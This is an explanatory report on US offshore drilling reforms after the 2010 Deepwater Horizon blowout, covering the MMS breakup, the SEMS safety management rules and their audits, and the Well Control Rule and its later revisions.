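# US offshore drilling reforms after Deepwater Horizon and how well they have lasted

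## The 2010 blowout and the breakup of the Minerals Management Service

The Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) is the seabed under US federal jurisdiction beyond the waters of the coastal states. The Interior Department leases tracts of it to oil and gas companies and regulates the drilling. On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and causing the largest oil spill in US waters. Interior then broke up its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), so that the officials who leased the seabed would no longer also enforce safety on it. It required companies to keep a documented safety management system, and it later tightened the rules on well design and on the equipment that seals a well in an emergency. Interior recombined leasing and safety enforcement in July 2026. It has hardly changed the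 management-system rule since 2013, but it has revised the well control rule several times.

### The accident

Macondo was an exploratory well 49 miles off Louisiana, drilled in about 5,000 feet of water to more than 13,000 feet below the sea floor. BP was the operator, the company responsible for drilling and production on the lease. As usual offshore, contractors did much of the work: Transocean ran the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. The crew had almost finished when oil and gas escaped up the well and exploded on the rig. According to BP's own accident report, *Deepwater Horizon*, 17 people were injured in addition to the eleven killed, and the flow lasted 87 days. More than four million barrels went into the Gulf. The blowout preventer (BOP), a stack of valves and cutting rams meant to seal the well in an emergency, had failed. A later engineering study by the National Academies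 found that industry and government had both wrongly trusted the BOP as a fail-safe.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Barack Obama, reported in January 2011. It traced the blowout to a string of mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and listed nine decisions that had raised the risk although a safer alternative was available. Seven of these decisions saved time. In one, people on the rig carried on without further checks after a pressure test of the well gave troubling results that nobody could explain. MMS had approved one of the nine, the plan to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well. The case against MMS was that it had been unable to stop the companies from making the fatal choices.

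### One agency with three missions

*Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue 2010), a study for the Congressional Research Service, traces MMS to a scandal over money rather than safety, in which companies were underpaying royalties on federal and Indian land and thieves were stealing oil from the fields. Interior Secretary James Watt created the agency in January 1982 and gave it offshore work that the US Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management had previously shared. A House committee supported this consolidation as a remedy for the old division of work, which it said had often caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

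By 2010 MMS had about 1,700 staff and a budget of roughly $348 million. It had three missions:

- It planned and held lease sales and managed the leased tracts.
- It collected royalties and other revenue, on average more than $13 billion a year, from leases on land as well as at sea.
- It wrote the safety and environmental rules, issued drilling permits, inspected rigs and platforms and punished violations.

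Revenue already had its own division inside the agency. Leasing and safety shared one.

The National Commission thought that this mixture had weakened the agency. The law governing the OCS calls for both "expeditious and orderly development" of oil and gas and protection of people and the environment. Lease revenue gave politicians a reason to prefer the first aim, and companies pressed for faster permits. The Commission argued that MMS, with no clear guidance on how to weigh the two aims, drifted toward development and deferred to industry. Under several administrations the agency tried to make safety management systems compulsory, but industry opposed the idea, and the agency adopted no such rule until September 2010, five months after the blowout. It also proposed wider reporting of accidents, but dropped the plan when the White House budget office sided with companies that complained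 of the cost. Operators therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The United States had the highest reported rate of offshore deaths among comparable countries but the lowest reported rate of injuries, which the Commission took as a sign of heavy under-reporting.

The agency also lacked money and expertise. Its budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation had stayed flat or fallen over twenty years while deepwater production in the Gulf boomed. Bob Graham, a former senator who co-chaired the Commission, said in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, a trade-press report from January 2011, that the regulators were "consistently outmatched". Penalties were also weak, with a maximum fine of $40,000 per day per incident when a drilling operation could cost more than a million dollars a day.

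The evidence that MMS was short of staff, skills and legal power is firmer than the evidence that leasing corrupted its safety work. MMS had ethical scandals, notably in a program that took royalties in oil instead of cash, but Hogue distinguishes misconduct by particular employees from conflict between an organization's goals, which may need a different remedy. The Commission's best examples of conflicting missions are also cases of outside pressure, from companies and from the White House budget office, and a separate safety bureau would face the same pressure. An expert committee wrote in the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) that nobody had presented compelling evidence of improper oversight by MMS or by the safety bureau that followed it.

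### What the Commission asked for

The National Commission wanted an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, with its own powers set by Congress. The president would appoint its director, with the Senate's consent, for a term of five or six years, which could outlast the president's own. The director would need a background in engineering or a similar technical field. Engineers and inspectors would have pay scales like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants. A second office would handle leasing and environmental science, and a third would handle revenue.

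Second, the Commission asked for stable funding from the industry. At the time, inspection fees brought in about $10 million a year, roughly 3 percent of the regulator's budget. The Commission proposed that companies pay the whole cost of their regulators, much as telecommunications firms pay for the Federal Communications Commission. It reasoned that future Congresses would have less incentive to cut a budget that taxpayers did not fund.

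It also asked for a different style of regulation. American offshore rules were mostly prescriptive, telling operators what equipment to fit and what tests to run. Regulators around the North Sea use a "safety case", in which the companies must show that the work is safe. The operator and the rig's owner assess the risks of a specific operation, plan how to manage them, bring every contractor into a single safety system and document all of it, which provides a basis for judging whether the system is good enough for that rig in that place. The Commission wanted stricter prescriptive rules with the safety case added to them, beginning with water deeper than 5,000 feet, complex geology and frontier areas such as the Arctic. Alongside government regulation, it urged the industry to set up a safety institute to audit its own members.

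### The breakup, step by step

By the time these recommendations appeared, the reorganization was well under way. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed Secretary's Order 3299 on May 19, 2010, less than a month after the rig sank and three days before Obama announced the Commission. Salazar set out the plan for two new bureaus and a revenue office in a Department of the Interior release the same day, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*.

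On June 18 Salazar renamed MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), an interim body. Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, took charge three days later. The implementation plan, issued in July, called for separating the revenue division first because it could move almost intact. A further order in September, the Department of the Interior's *Organizational Changes Under the Assistant Secretary* (2010), reassigned the revenue work, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) opened on October 1, 2010.

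Separating leasing from safety took a year longer. The planners had warned that the two were "tightly interconnected", and Bromwich's staff spent months working out who should do what. They also studied the United Kingdom and Norway, which had carried out similar reforms after offshore accidents. In July 2011, Bromwich told Congress that the separation was meant to give the engineers who review permits and the inspectors who visit rigs independence, more control of their budget and a clearer mission (Department of the Interior, *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*, 2011). He also complained that a House spending bill had left out the $55 million increase in inspection fees that Interior had requested.

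Two new bureaus replaced BOEMRE on October 1, 2011, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Completes Reorganization of the Former MMS* (2011). The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety.

| Body | Period | Work | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | January 1982 to June 2010 | Leasing, revenue and safety | Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management |
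| BOEMRE | June 2010 to September 2011 | Leasing and safety; revenue until October 2010 | Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management |
| ONRR | From October 1, 2010 | Collecting, auditing and paying out royalties and other revenue, onshore and offshore | Assistant Secretary for Policy, Management and Budget |
| BOEM | From October 1, 2011 | Lease sales, resource evaluation, environmental review, exploration and development plans, renewable energy | Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management |
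| BSEE | From October 1, 2011 | Safety rules, drilling permits, inspections, investigations, penalties, oil spill response plans | Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management |

A company that wanted to drill now bid for its lease at a BOEM sale, sent BOEM its exploration plan, applied to BSEE for the drilling permit, and paid any royalties to ONRR. The final version of Order 3299, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), made an exception for offshore wind by keeping inspection and enforcement for renewable energy out of BSEE until there was enough activity to justify a transfer.

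The last column of the table matters most for the conflict between the agency's missions. Revenue collection moved completely out of the old chain of command. Leasing and safety got separate directors and budgets, but both directors still answered to the same Assistant Secretary, so one political appointee would have to settle any dispute between them. The National Commission called the planned split a significant improvement but said it still did not fully insulate safety from the pressure to raise production and revenue.

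### Order, rule and statute

Salazar could do all this without a vote in Congress because Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1950 moved the powers of Interior's bureaus to the Secretary, who may delegate them to any office in the department unless a law forbids it. Watt had created MMS in the same way. The next Secretary can undo a Secretary's order as quickly as it was made by signing another one. By its terms, Order 3299 stayed in force only until it was "amended, superseded, or revoked" or the department wrote its contents into its internal manual.

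A regulation is harder to change than an order. To make or change one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The requirements for safety management systems and well control are regulations of this kind, so an order cannot override them. In July 2026, the Department of the Interior needed only a new order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, to merge BOEM and BSEE, but both bureaus' regulations stayed in force.

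The strongest form is a statute, which only Congress can repeal or amend, but it protects only what it spells out. Hogue gives the example of the Special Trustee, a position Congress created at Interior in 1994 to oversee the reform of funds that the government holds for American Indians. Five years later the Secretary issued an order that placed a deputy chosen by the department between the Trustee and most of the Trustee's staff, and the Trustee resigned within days. Congress can prevent this by barring a department head from reorganizing a particular agency, as it did for the Federal Emergency Management Agency after Hurricane Katrina.

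Salazar wanted a statute to establish the agency. On May 18, 2010, the day before he signed Order 3299, he told a Senate committee that an agency of this size "should not exist by fiat of a secretarial order". The National Commission likewise advised Interior to reorganize as far as it could on its own authority, then ask Congress to make the result permanent.

Congress came fairly close to breaking up MMS by law. Representative Nick Rahall introduced the main House bill, H.R. 3534, in September 2009, before the spill. It would have made the agency bigger by combining nearly all of MMS with the oil and gas program for federal land. The version the House passed on July 30, 2010, after the blowout, would instead have abolished MMS and set up three bodies for leasing, safety and revenue, covering both onshore and offshore activity, with leaders who needed Senate confirmation. In the Senate,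 S. 3516 would have directed the Secretary of the Interior to create three similar bodies and remove conflicts of interest as far as practicable. The Democratic and Republican leaders each copied those provisions into their own spill bills. A rival House bill, H.R. 3736, would have moved MMS out of the Interior Department.

None of these bills became law. In the next Congress, members tried again with H.R. 3404 and S. 917, and Salazar and Bromwich answered questions about the reorganization at hearings in both chambers. The proposals mostly followed what Interior was already doing, apart from a House plan for a new Under Secretary to raise the standing of energy production. Both bills had stalled by July 2012, according to Hagerty's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* (2012). Congress had funded BOEM, BSEE and ONRR through spending acts, but no statute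 had created them, and Hagerty pointed out that a later administration could redistribute their work without going to Congress.

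## The rule requiring safety management systems

A Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS) is an operator's documented system for finding and controlling its own risks. It covers who is responsible for what, how the company looks for hazards before work starts, how it approves changes, and how it checks that crews follow the procedures. The SEMS rule requires the company to have a working method for keeping all its critical equipment fit for use, whereas an ordinary safety regulation might require a particular valve and regular tests of it.

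The idea behind the rule is twenty years older than the Macondo disaster. In 1990 the Marine Board, an expert body of the National Research Council, found that the regulator's detailed rules had forced the industry into a "compliance mentality". According to the history in BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*, the Board thought this made companies worse at identifying all the risks of their operations. A company could pass every inspection and still overlook a danger that no rule covered. The Board recommended a more systematic approach, and the regulator, MMS, agreed.

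### From voluntary standard to federal rule

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, worked with MMS on a standard and published it in May 1993 as Recommended Practice 75 (API RP 75). In 1994 MMS announced that companies following the standard would meet the spirit of what it wanted. API revised the standard in 1998 to add more on contractors, including those on mobile drilling rigs, but it remained voluntary.

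In 1998, when SEMS were still voluntary, operators responsible for 98 percent of production on the OCS reported that they had one. By 2006 the figure was about 60 percent, according to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the BOEMRE rule that made the systems compulsory. Counted by company rather than by production, only 54 percent of operators had a SEMS in 2009, and some of those had adopted only parts of the standard.

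MMS first asked for comments on a compulsory system in May 2006. On June 17, 2009, ten months before the blowout, it proposed to require four of the standard's thirteen elements: hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures and mechanical integrity, which means keeping critical equipment fit for use. Its staff had traced most offshore accidents to a failure in one or more of these four. Most of the companies and trade groups that commented wanted SEMS to stay voluntary. They said the industry's safety record was excellent and a mandate would take away the flexibility a management system needs. Some added that rewriting their existing programs to suit the regulator would create records without preventing accidents. MMS also received five comments in favor of requiring the whole standard.

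After the blowout, BOEMRE, the successor to the Minerals Management Service, made all thirteen elements of a safety management system compulsory. Its final rule, published on October 15, 2010 and now known as SEMS I, gave operators until November 15, 2011 to comply. BOEMRE answered the claim about the safety record with ten years of data showing that most accidents and violations involved human factors, not equipment failure. It also rejected a suggestion to impose SEMS only on companies with bad records, because past performance alone does not determine risk.

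BOEMRE's cost estimates imply that the rule would most affect operators without a SEMS. BOEMRE estimated that a moderately active operator without one would spend $365,000 to set it up and $225,000 a year to maintain it. It counted no start-up cost for the most active operators because they all already had a SEMS. BP, one of the Gulf's largest producers, was presumably among them, so having a system had not been enough to prevent Macondo. The rule could make more companies adopt a SEMS, but it was less clear what it could do about a company whose system looked complete on paper and failed on the rig.

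### What SEMS II added

BSEE completed a second rule in April 2013. Known as SEMS II, it dealt more directly with what workers could do and who checked the operator. The Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) lists six additions:

- Stop-work authority makes everyone who sees an activity creating imminent danger responsible for stopping it.
- Ultimate work authority means that the operator must make clear who has the final say on safety at a facility at any given time.
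- An employee participation plan sets out how workers and managers will deal with hazards together.
- Anyone on the facility can report unsafe conditions or possible violations to BSEE.
- Supervisors, crews and the person in charge must sign the job safety analysis, a written review of the hazards in a particular task.
- An accredited outside firm must carry out the audits. Under SEMS I, operators could use their own qualified staff.

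The first four became new elements of the system, bringing the total to seventeen. Stop-work authority and ultimate work authority apply in situations like the unexplained pressure test at Macondo, when someone may have doubts and it is unclear who should decide. Operators had to comply with most of SEMS II by June 2014 and with the audit requirements a year later.

### One change on a rig

Suppose an operator wants to replace a pump on a drilling rig with a more powerful model. The requirements for the work itself are in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the current text of the rule, and BSEE describes the audit process in its *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs* (2024). Swapping the pump for an equivalent one would need no special review. A pump with different capabilities is a change, and the operator has to take it through several steps:

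1. Under its management of change procedure, the operator records the technical reason for the new pump, its effect on safety and the environment, and the time needed. It reviews the change before making it, and management must approve.
2. People with experience of the operation bring the rig's hazards analysis up to date. They consider earlier incidents, the controls in place, and what could happen to the crew and the sea if those controls failed.
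3. The operator revises its written procedures, including the limits within which the crew may run the equipment. It trains the affected workers, contractors included, before anyone starts the pump.
4. For the installation, the crew's supervisor goes through the job step by step and writes down the hazards and precautions. Everyone on the job signs, and the person in charge of the facility approves the analysis before work begins.
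5. At the next audit, which comes around every three years, the outside auditors examine records in the operator's offices and visit 15 percent of its facilities. If this rig is in the sample, they might find that the crew installed the pump correctly but that nobody updated the drawings.
6. The operator then sends BSEE a corrective action plan naming the person who will fix the problem. It must update the plan every 90 days until the work is finished.

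Correcting the drawings would solve the problem for this pump. To prevent similar mistakes, the operator would also have to revise its approval process so that nobody could close a change until the drawings matched the equipment.

A contractor usually owns the rig, but the rule places these duties on the operator. Before work starts, the operator must look into the contractor's safety record and agree with the contractor in writing on the safety practices that will apply. If the operator fails in its duties, the regulator can cite it, seek a fine or, for serious and widespread failures, bar it from operating on the OCS. BOEMRE promised to consider whether an operator had reported the deficiencies found in a regular audit, along with a schedule for fixing them.

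### What the audits found

The first audits gave little usable evidence. Seventy-three operators met the first deadline, in November 2013, and BSEE cited twelve that missed it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BSEE cites 12 offshore operators for not meeting SEMS deadline*. The reports varied so much in format and method that BSEE (2014) ruled out reliable statistical analysis. BSEE had also heard that some operators ran several audits to avoid reporting systemic failures. In Oil & Gas Journal's *OTC*, a report from an industry conference, a BSEE official said many companies ran hazards analysis and management of change as separate programs and did not seem to understand how the elements fit together.

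In February 2024, BSEE published its analysis of 50 audit reports from the fourth cycle, which ran from late 2020 to 2023. The analysis found persistent problems with five elements: the four that MMS had picked out in 2009, and safe work practices, which include managing contractors.

| | Second cycle | Third cycle | Fourth cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports received | 60 | 52 | 50 |
| Deficiencies per audit, all 17 elements | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
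| Deficiencies per audit, five weakest elements | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Deficiencies per audit, other twelve elements | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Share of deficiencies in the five weakest elements | 49% | 62% | 63% |

All of the improvement since the second cycle came in the other twelve elements. Average deficiencies in the five elements that matter most for day-to-day risk rose and then fell, but not below where they started. BSEE called this "stalled progress". The averages are a little rough, but dividing BSEE's count of deficiencies in the five elements by the number of reports shows the same pattern (4.0, 5.9 and 4.4). Mergers among operators account for most of the fall in the number of reports, so part of the overall improvement may come from weaker companies disappearing.

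Most of the deficiencies are cases where crews and companies did not do what their own documents require. Auditors found workers who did not consistently follow the rules for isolating machinery before repairs, critical equipment that had missed its inspections, and procedures that nobody had revised after a change. Mechanical integrity problems accounted for the largest share, 19 percent, and will probably become more serious as the equipment ages. The median deepwater platform was less than 12 years old in 2012 and nearly 20 by the end of the fourth cycle.

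It is harder to tell which companies do worst. For the third cycle, BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations* found more deficiencies among operators with older facilities in shallow water than among deepwater operators. The fourth-cycle analysis repeats this finding, but gives averages of 9.5 deficiencies for deepwater operators and 11.5 for the rest. These figures cannot both be right if the average for all operators is 7.8, which is lower than either.

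Auditors also visit few drilling rigs. Of the 48 rigs active in early 2023, they had never visited 24, and they had visited only 13 during the fourth cycle. They had visited about 84 percent of the production facilities in water deeper than 200 meters. This gap matters because Macondo was a drilling accident. Rigs work on short contracts, and operators argue that a newly hired rig has few records to examine or that a departing one is not worth auditing. BSEE doubted that the current rule lets it require audits of these rigs. Auditors also rarely looked at the plugging of old wells or at well work done without a drilling rig, although the rule covers both.

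Many corrective actions were, in BSEE's words, "remedial or superficial in nature". One operator emailed its incident investigators to remind them to include corrective actions in their reports. Another removed some lifting slings with unreadable tags. For the five weakest elements, between 17 and 34 percent of the proposed actions fixed only the visible symptom, and at most 10 percent involved monitoring whether a process kept working. Three audit reports described earlier deficiencies that the operator had left uncorrected. BSEE said it would ask operators to explain how each fix would last. It also planned to warn company leaders that it could begin enforcement action if management still failed to correct the underlying deficiencies.

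It is unknown whether this has worked. In February 2026 BSEE's SEMS page still listed the fourth-cycle analysis as the latest, and no fifth-cycle analysis has appeared. Audits under a separate training rule offer a more recent, discouraging sign. In August 2026 the Marine Minerals Administration, the bureau formed by the merger of BSEE and BOEM, reported in *Improvements Needed in Production Safety System Training* (2026) that some operators were failing to evaluate their contractors' training and that some computer-based courses ran unmonitored.

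### Paperwork, contractors and the safety case

The Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies, foresaw some of this in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* (2012). Its committee concluded that audits improve safety only if the operator spots trends in the results, acts on them and records what it did. The committee also wanted government inspectors to stay on a facility long enough to watch several activities, because problems in a company's safety culture do not show up in a quick visit. The National Academies described a conventional inspection as measuring or testing something and comparing the result with a minimum requirement. That method works for a valve but is a poor way to find out whether a crew feels free to stop a job.

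BSEE itself concluded in 2024 that the rule concentrates on documentation and does too little to make companies combine the elements into one approach to risk. The industry had predicted something similar in 2009, and the problem resembles the compliance mentality that SEMS was supposed to cure. But under the voluntary system, almost half of operators had no SEMS at all. By the fourth audit cycle, every operator on the OCS was submitting audits, and the reports showed programs in place for all seventeen elements. The mandate clearly got companies to build the systems, but there is much less evidence that it changed how people work offshore.

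One commenter on SEMS II proposed an independent, anonymous survey of each operator's safety culture at least every three years. BSEE saw value in the idea and said it might take it up later, but it has not added such a survey to the rule.

Outside auditors were meant to make the audits more honest, since employees may hesitate to criticize their own managers. But the operator still chooses and pays the outside firm, and an insider may know better where the real problems are. The fourth-cycle reports suggest that accreditation has not resolved these concerns. BSEE noticed that certain auditors put very similar and very general praise into many of their reports, often for the operator's openness or commitment. The same reports also listed hundreds of deficiencies, so the auditors were not simply approving everything.

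The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, raised different criticisms in its 2016 report on Macondo. The most basic was that the rule sets no target for reducing risk. It requires operators to identify, evaluate and "manage" hazards but does not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. North Sea regulators use the standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company must keep reducing a risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. A study posted by BSEE (2023) recommended bringing parts of this concept into the SEMS rule or API RP 75. Such a target lets the regulator act on more than missing documents, but it also requires officials who can judge whether a company could reasonably have done more.

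The Board also objected that the rule puts too little direct responsibility on contractors. Some commenters had raised this in 2011, when SEMS II was still a proposal, and suggested that contractors have their own SEMS. BSEE replied in the Federal Register that it was considering the idea and that operators already had to verify their contractors' training and written safety practices. Holding one company accountable for everything on a lease stops operator and contractor from blaming each other. But contractor management is one of the weak points in the audits, and the rig owner often knows more about the rig than the operator does.

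The Board's third complaint was about worker participation. SEMS II at least gave workers a participation plan, a right to stop work and a way to report to the government, but counts of deficiencies do not show whether workers dare to use them.

The safety case that the National Commission recommended would answer several of these objections, because it deals with one particular operation and involves the rig's owner as well as the operator. A SEMS covers the whole company, and the operator has to show it to the regulator only on request. Supporters of the safety case point to Europe's record. A law review article by Weaver cites a US offshore death rate more than four times the European one between 2004 and 2009. The Commission thought differences in regulation probably explained the gap. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot separate the effect of regulation from the effects of differences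 in the work, the facilities or the labor force.

The practical objection to safety cases is that the government needs staff who can judge them, and MMS had too few. The workload could also be large, because the OCS had more than 1,600 production structures at the start of 2023, many of them small and unstaffed. The Commission's plan to begin with very deep water and frontier areas would have avoided most of that burden. The two approaches also differ less than they seem to, because the regulator has long reviewed companies' plans for deepwater projects in a way that resembles a safety case, as the National Academies pointed out in 2023.

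### The update that has not arrived

In December 2019, API published a fourth edition of RP 75, which reorganizes the standard into 14 elements and builds four principles into each: commitment, risk management, human performance and continual improvement. According to API's *Recommended Practice 75*, the new edition also extends the system to contractors and subcontractors. These changes address at least two of the complaints about the current rule, that it treats the elements separately and how it deals with contractors.

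The new edition of the industry standard is not binding, because a regulation that cites a standard adopts only the edition it names. The SEMS rule names the third edition, from 2004. BSEE supported adopting the new edition in its 2024 analysis, and its *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed a rule to do so, known as SEMS III, at the proposal stage. The rule would also cover the cybersecurity of offshore control systems and update the audit requirements.

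Interior has since updated the industry standards in its offshore regulations without adopting the new edition. In June 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) added 23 standards and updated the citations of 40 more. Most concern oil and gas measurement. The safety standards cover structures, bolts, well workovers and equipment integrity, but not management systems. The same rule amended several sections of the SEMS regulation, but the text in force in mid-August still had the same seventeen elements and cited API RP 75 under its old title.

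SEMS III is also missing from the planned rules that the Department of the Interior (2026) named in its regulatory plan for the year, although the plan does include a revision of the well control rule. Because the plan is a statement of priorities, the omission suggests that Interior is in no hurry to pursue SEMS III, but it does not prove that Interior has dropped the rule.

Some operators are adopting the fourth edition anyway, which is how API RP 75 spread in the 1990s before voluntary use declined. Maritime Magazines' *New RP 75 Training Supports a Safer Offshore Future* (November 2025) describes the friction adoption can cause when a contractor's crew arrives with its usual checklist and the supervisor wants controls designed for that facility. If Interior does issue SEMS III, the new rule may be less durable than the old one, because the 2025 agenda includes a proposal to make every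 future offshore regulation expire after five years unless the department extends it.

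## The Well Control Rule and its revisions

The Well Control Rule sets specific requirements for the drilling fluid, the well's steel lining and the equipment that can cut and seal a well in an emergency, whereas the SEMS rule leaves each operator to work out how to control its own risks. BSEE published the Well Control Rule on April 29, 2016, six years after the Macondo blowout. Interior relaxed it in 2019 and tightened parts of it in 2023, then proposed in February 2026 to relax some of those parts again.

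### Why it took six years

Interior issued a first set of drilling safety rules in October 2010, within six months of the accident. The larger changes to BOPs came after the investigations, which by BSEE's later count produced 424 recommendations in 26 reports. Meanwhile, the industry revised its main BOP standard, API Standard 53, and published the new edition in November 2012. BSEE held meetings and workshops with companies and standards bodies before it proposed a rule in April 2015, then spent another year addressing the comments. BSEE explains this timing by saying that it acted quickly on some recommendations and wanted more advice on others.

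Operators kept losing control of wells about as often as they had before 2010, with eight cases in 2013 and seven in 2014. In one 2013 case, a blowout at a Walter Oil and Gas well, the crew missed important warning signs and critical equipment failed. All 44 workers escaped, but the fire burned for more than three days and destroyed the rig.

After the rule was published, operators still had until 2021 to fit a second set of cutting rams on subsea blowout preventers, and until 2023 to make sure the rams could center the pipe between their blades.

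### What the 2016 rule required

A subsea blowout preventer (BOP) sits on top of the well at the sea floor. It has a rubber ring that squeezes shut around the pipe, pipe rams that close around it, and shear rams that cut through it. The 2016 rule required one ring, two sets of pipe rams and two sets of shear rams. Both sets of shear rams had to be able to cut the drill pipe and any wires in the hole, and at least one had to seal the well afterward. If the BOP lost both hydraulic supply and communication with the rig, it had to close the shear rams automatically, using pressurized fluid stored on the sea floor.

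The rule did not require rams to cut the thick joints between lengths of pipe or the heavy sections near the drill bit, because no available ram could cut some of them. BSEE considered requiring the industry to install equipment within ten years that could cut anything except the bit. It postponed the requirement because it lacked technical and cost data, and planned to finish reviewing the technology within seven years.

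Crews had to test the BOP under pressure at least every 14 days, or every 30 days for the rams that both cut and seal. This relaxed the requirement for repairing wells and plugging old ones, which had been every seven days. BSEE expected the value of the time saved to exceed the new costs of the entire rule over ten years. Most commenters, mainly from industry, wanted a 21-day interval for all work, arguing that the tests wear out the equipment. BSEE estimated that the longer interval would save another $400 million a year, but refused because nobody had supplied adequate new data showing that a BOP tested every 21 days would be as reliable.

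The other main requirements concerned people away from the rig:

- **Monitoring from shore.** For wells with a subsea BOP, and some other demanding wells, operators had to send live data to qualified staff on land. BSEE wanted an "additional pair of eyes". It dropped a plan to require continuous contact with the rig after companies objected that this could weaken the crew's authority.
- **Independent verification.** An engineering organization approved by BSEE had to certify that the BOP could cut the pipe in use. It also had to report every year on the condition of each subsea BOP. Until a year after BSEE published a list of approved organizations, operators could use other qualified engineers.
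- **Failure reporting.** Operators had 30 days to tell BSEE and the manufacturer about a BOP component that did not meet its specification, so that the manufacturer could warn other users. They also had to investigate the cause.
- **Containment.** Operators needed access to equipment for capping a runaway well at the sea floor or capturing its oil, and the means to deploy it.

### The drilling margin in numbers

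Drillers fill the well with a heavy fluid, called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. If the mud is too light, oil or gas flows into the well. Drillers call this a kick, and it can grow into a blowout. Mud that is too heavy fractures the rock and drains into the cracks. The column of mud can then drop until it no longer holds back the oil and gas, which also causes a kick.

The drilling margin is the gap between the weight of the mud and the weight at which the rock would fracture. The 2016 rule set it at 0.5 pounds per gallon (ppg) by default. If the rock fractures at 14.0 ppg, the mud can weigh at most 13.5 ppg. To convert a mud weight into pressure in pounds per square inch (psi), drillers multiply it by 0.052 and by the depth in feet. At 15,000 feet:

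- The rock fractures at 0.052 × 14.0 × 15,000 = 10,920 psi.
- The heaviest permitted mud exerts 0.052 × 13.5 × 15,000 = 10,530 psi.
- The margin is therefore 390 psi.

The pressure of the oil and gas in the rock determines whether this section can be drilled. If 13.0 ppg mud would balance it, the driller can choose any weight between 13.0 and 13.5 ppg. If balancing it takes 13.6 ppg mud, or 10,608 psi, the heaviest permitted mud, at 13.5 ppg, falls 78 psi short. Mud between 13.6 and 14.0 ppg would hold back the oil and gas without fracturing the rock, but the default rule forbids it, so the well can't be drilled as planned.

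The operator could stop earlier, line the weak section with steel casing and continue drilling below it with heavier mud. But each string of casing has to fit inside the one above, so the hole gets narrower, and companies warned that some wells would never reach their target. The problem is common in the Gulf, especially beneath salt and in sands that earlier production has depleted.

BSEE responded by allowing exceptions case by case. An operator can submit data from nearby wells, seismic surveys or risk models to justify a smaller margin. With a margin of 0.3 ppg, the limit in the example rises to 13.7 ppg and the driller can use mud between 13.6 and 13.7 ppg. This leaves less room for error, because the margin shrinks from 390 psi to 234 psi.

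According to BSEE, companies drilled 305 wells between August 2016 and March 2018, and the agency approved exceptions allowing a drilling margin below 0.5 pounds per gallon for 32 of them, or about one in ten. The default margin therefore seems not to have stopped most drilling, although this count leaves out any wells that companies abandoned at the planning stage.

### The 2019 revision

President Donald Trump ordered a review of the rule in April 2017, and the revised version appeared in May 2019. The Interior Department's press release, *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations*, listed 274 of the original 342 provisions as unchanged and 68 as revised, along with 33 new ones. The rule's introduction puts the number of provisions revised or added to at 71. By either count, about 80 percent of the original provisions were unchanged, but these counts give a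 change of wording the same weight as a change in test frequency.

The text of BSEE's revision made several changes of substance:

- **Pressure tests.** The default stayed at 14 days, but operators could apply to test every 21 days. They needed a system that continuously monitors the condition of the BOP, and had to send BSEE its data every quarter. BSEE committed itself to approving any plan that met the conditions.
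- **Monitoring.** Operators still had to transmit live data and have qualified people able to watch it, but those people no longer had to be on shore.
- **Verification.** Operators could hire any qualified independent engineer or firm, without BSEE's prior approval. The annual report on the BOP's condition disappeared.
- **Drilling margin.** The 0.5 ppg default stayed. Operators could now seek an exception before applying for the drilling permit. If they lost mud into the rock while drilling, they could notify BSEE and follow an API bulletin instead of stopping to wait for approval. In some circumstances the bulletin allows up to 300 feet of further drilling.
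- **Laboratory tests.** After cutting pipe in a qualification test, the rams had to hold a seal for 5 minutes. The 2016 rule had required 30.

BSEE's 2018 proposal would have gone further by letting one set of shear rams cut the wires and the other cut the large casing. Commenters pointed out that the BOP would then have no full backup if one set failed. BSEE agreed and kept the requirement that each set cut everything on the list. It had also proposed dropping the requirement to center the pipe, but it kept that too and let the rams meet it through the shape of their blades. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, looked at three prominent sections and saw signs that the staff who revised them had been cautious.

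The case for 21-day tests was not especially strong. BSEE pointed out that Brazil, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom allowed them. It also accepted a commenter's comparison of two rigs with similar BOPs, which showed no loss of reliability on the overseas rig tested every 21 days compared with the Gulf rig tested every 14. Two rigs are a small sample for equipment that has to work in rare emergencies. The better argument for the change is that operators had to add continuous monitoring in return for fewer tests, and still had to test the opening and closing of the pipe rams and rubber rings every seven days.

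### Objections, waivers and the lawsuit

Interior mainly defended the changes by saying that none contradicted any of the 424 recommendations made after the accident. BSEE did this comparison itself, and it offers less assurance than it seems to. For example, one recommendation was to define safe drilling margins better, which either a strict or a lenient rule could do.

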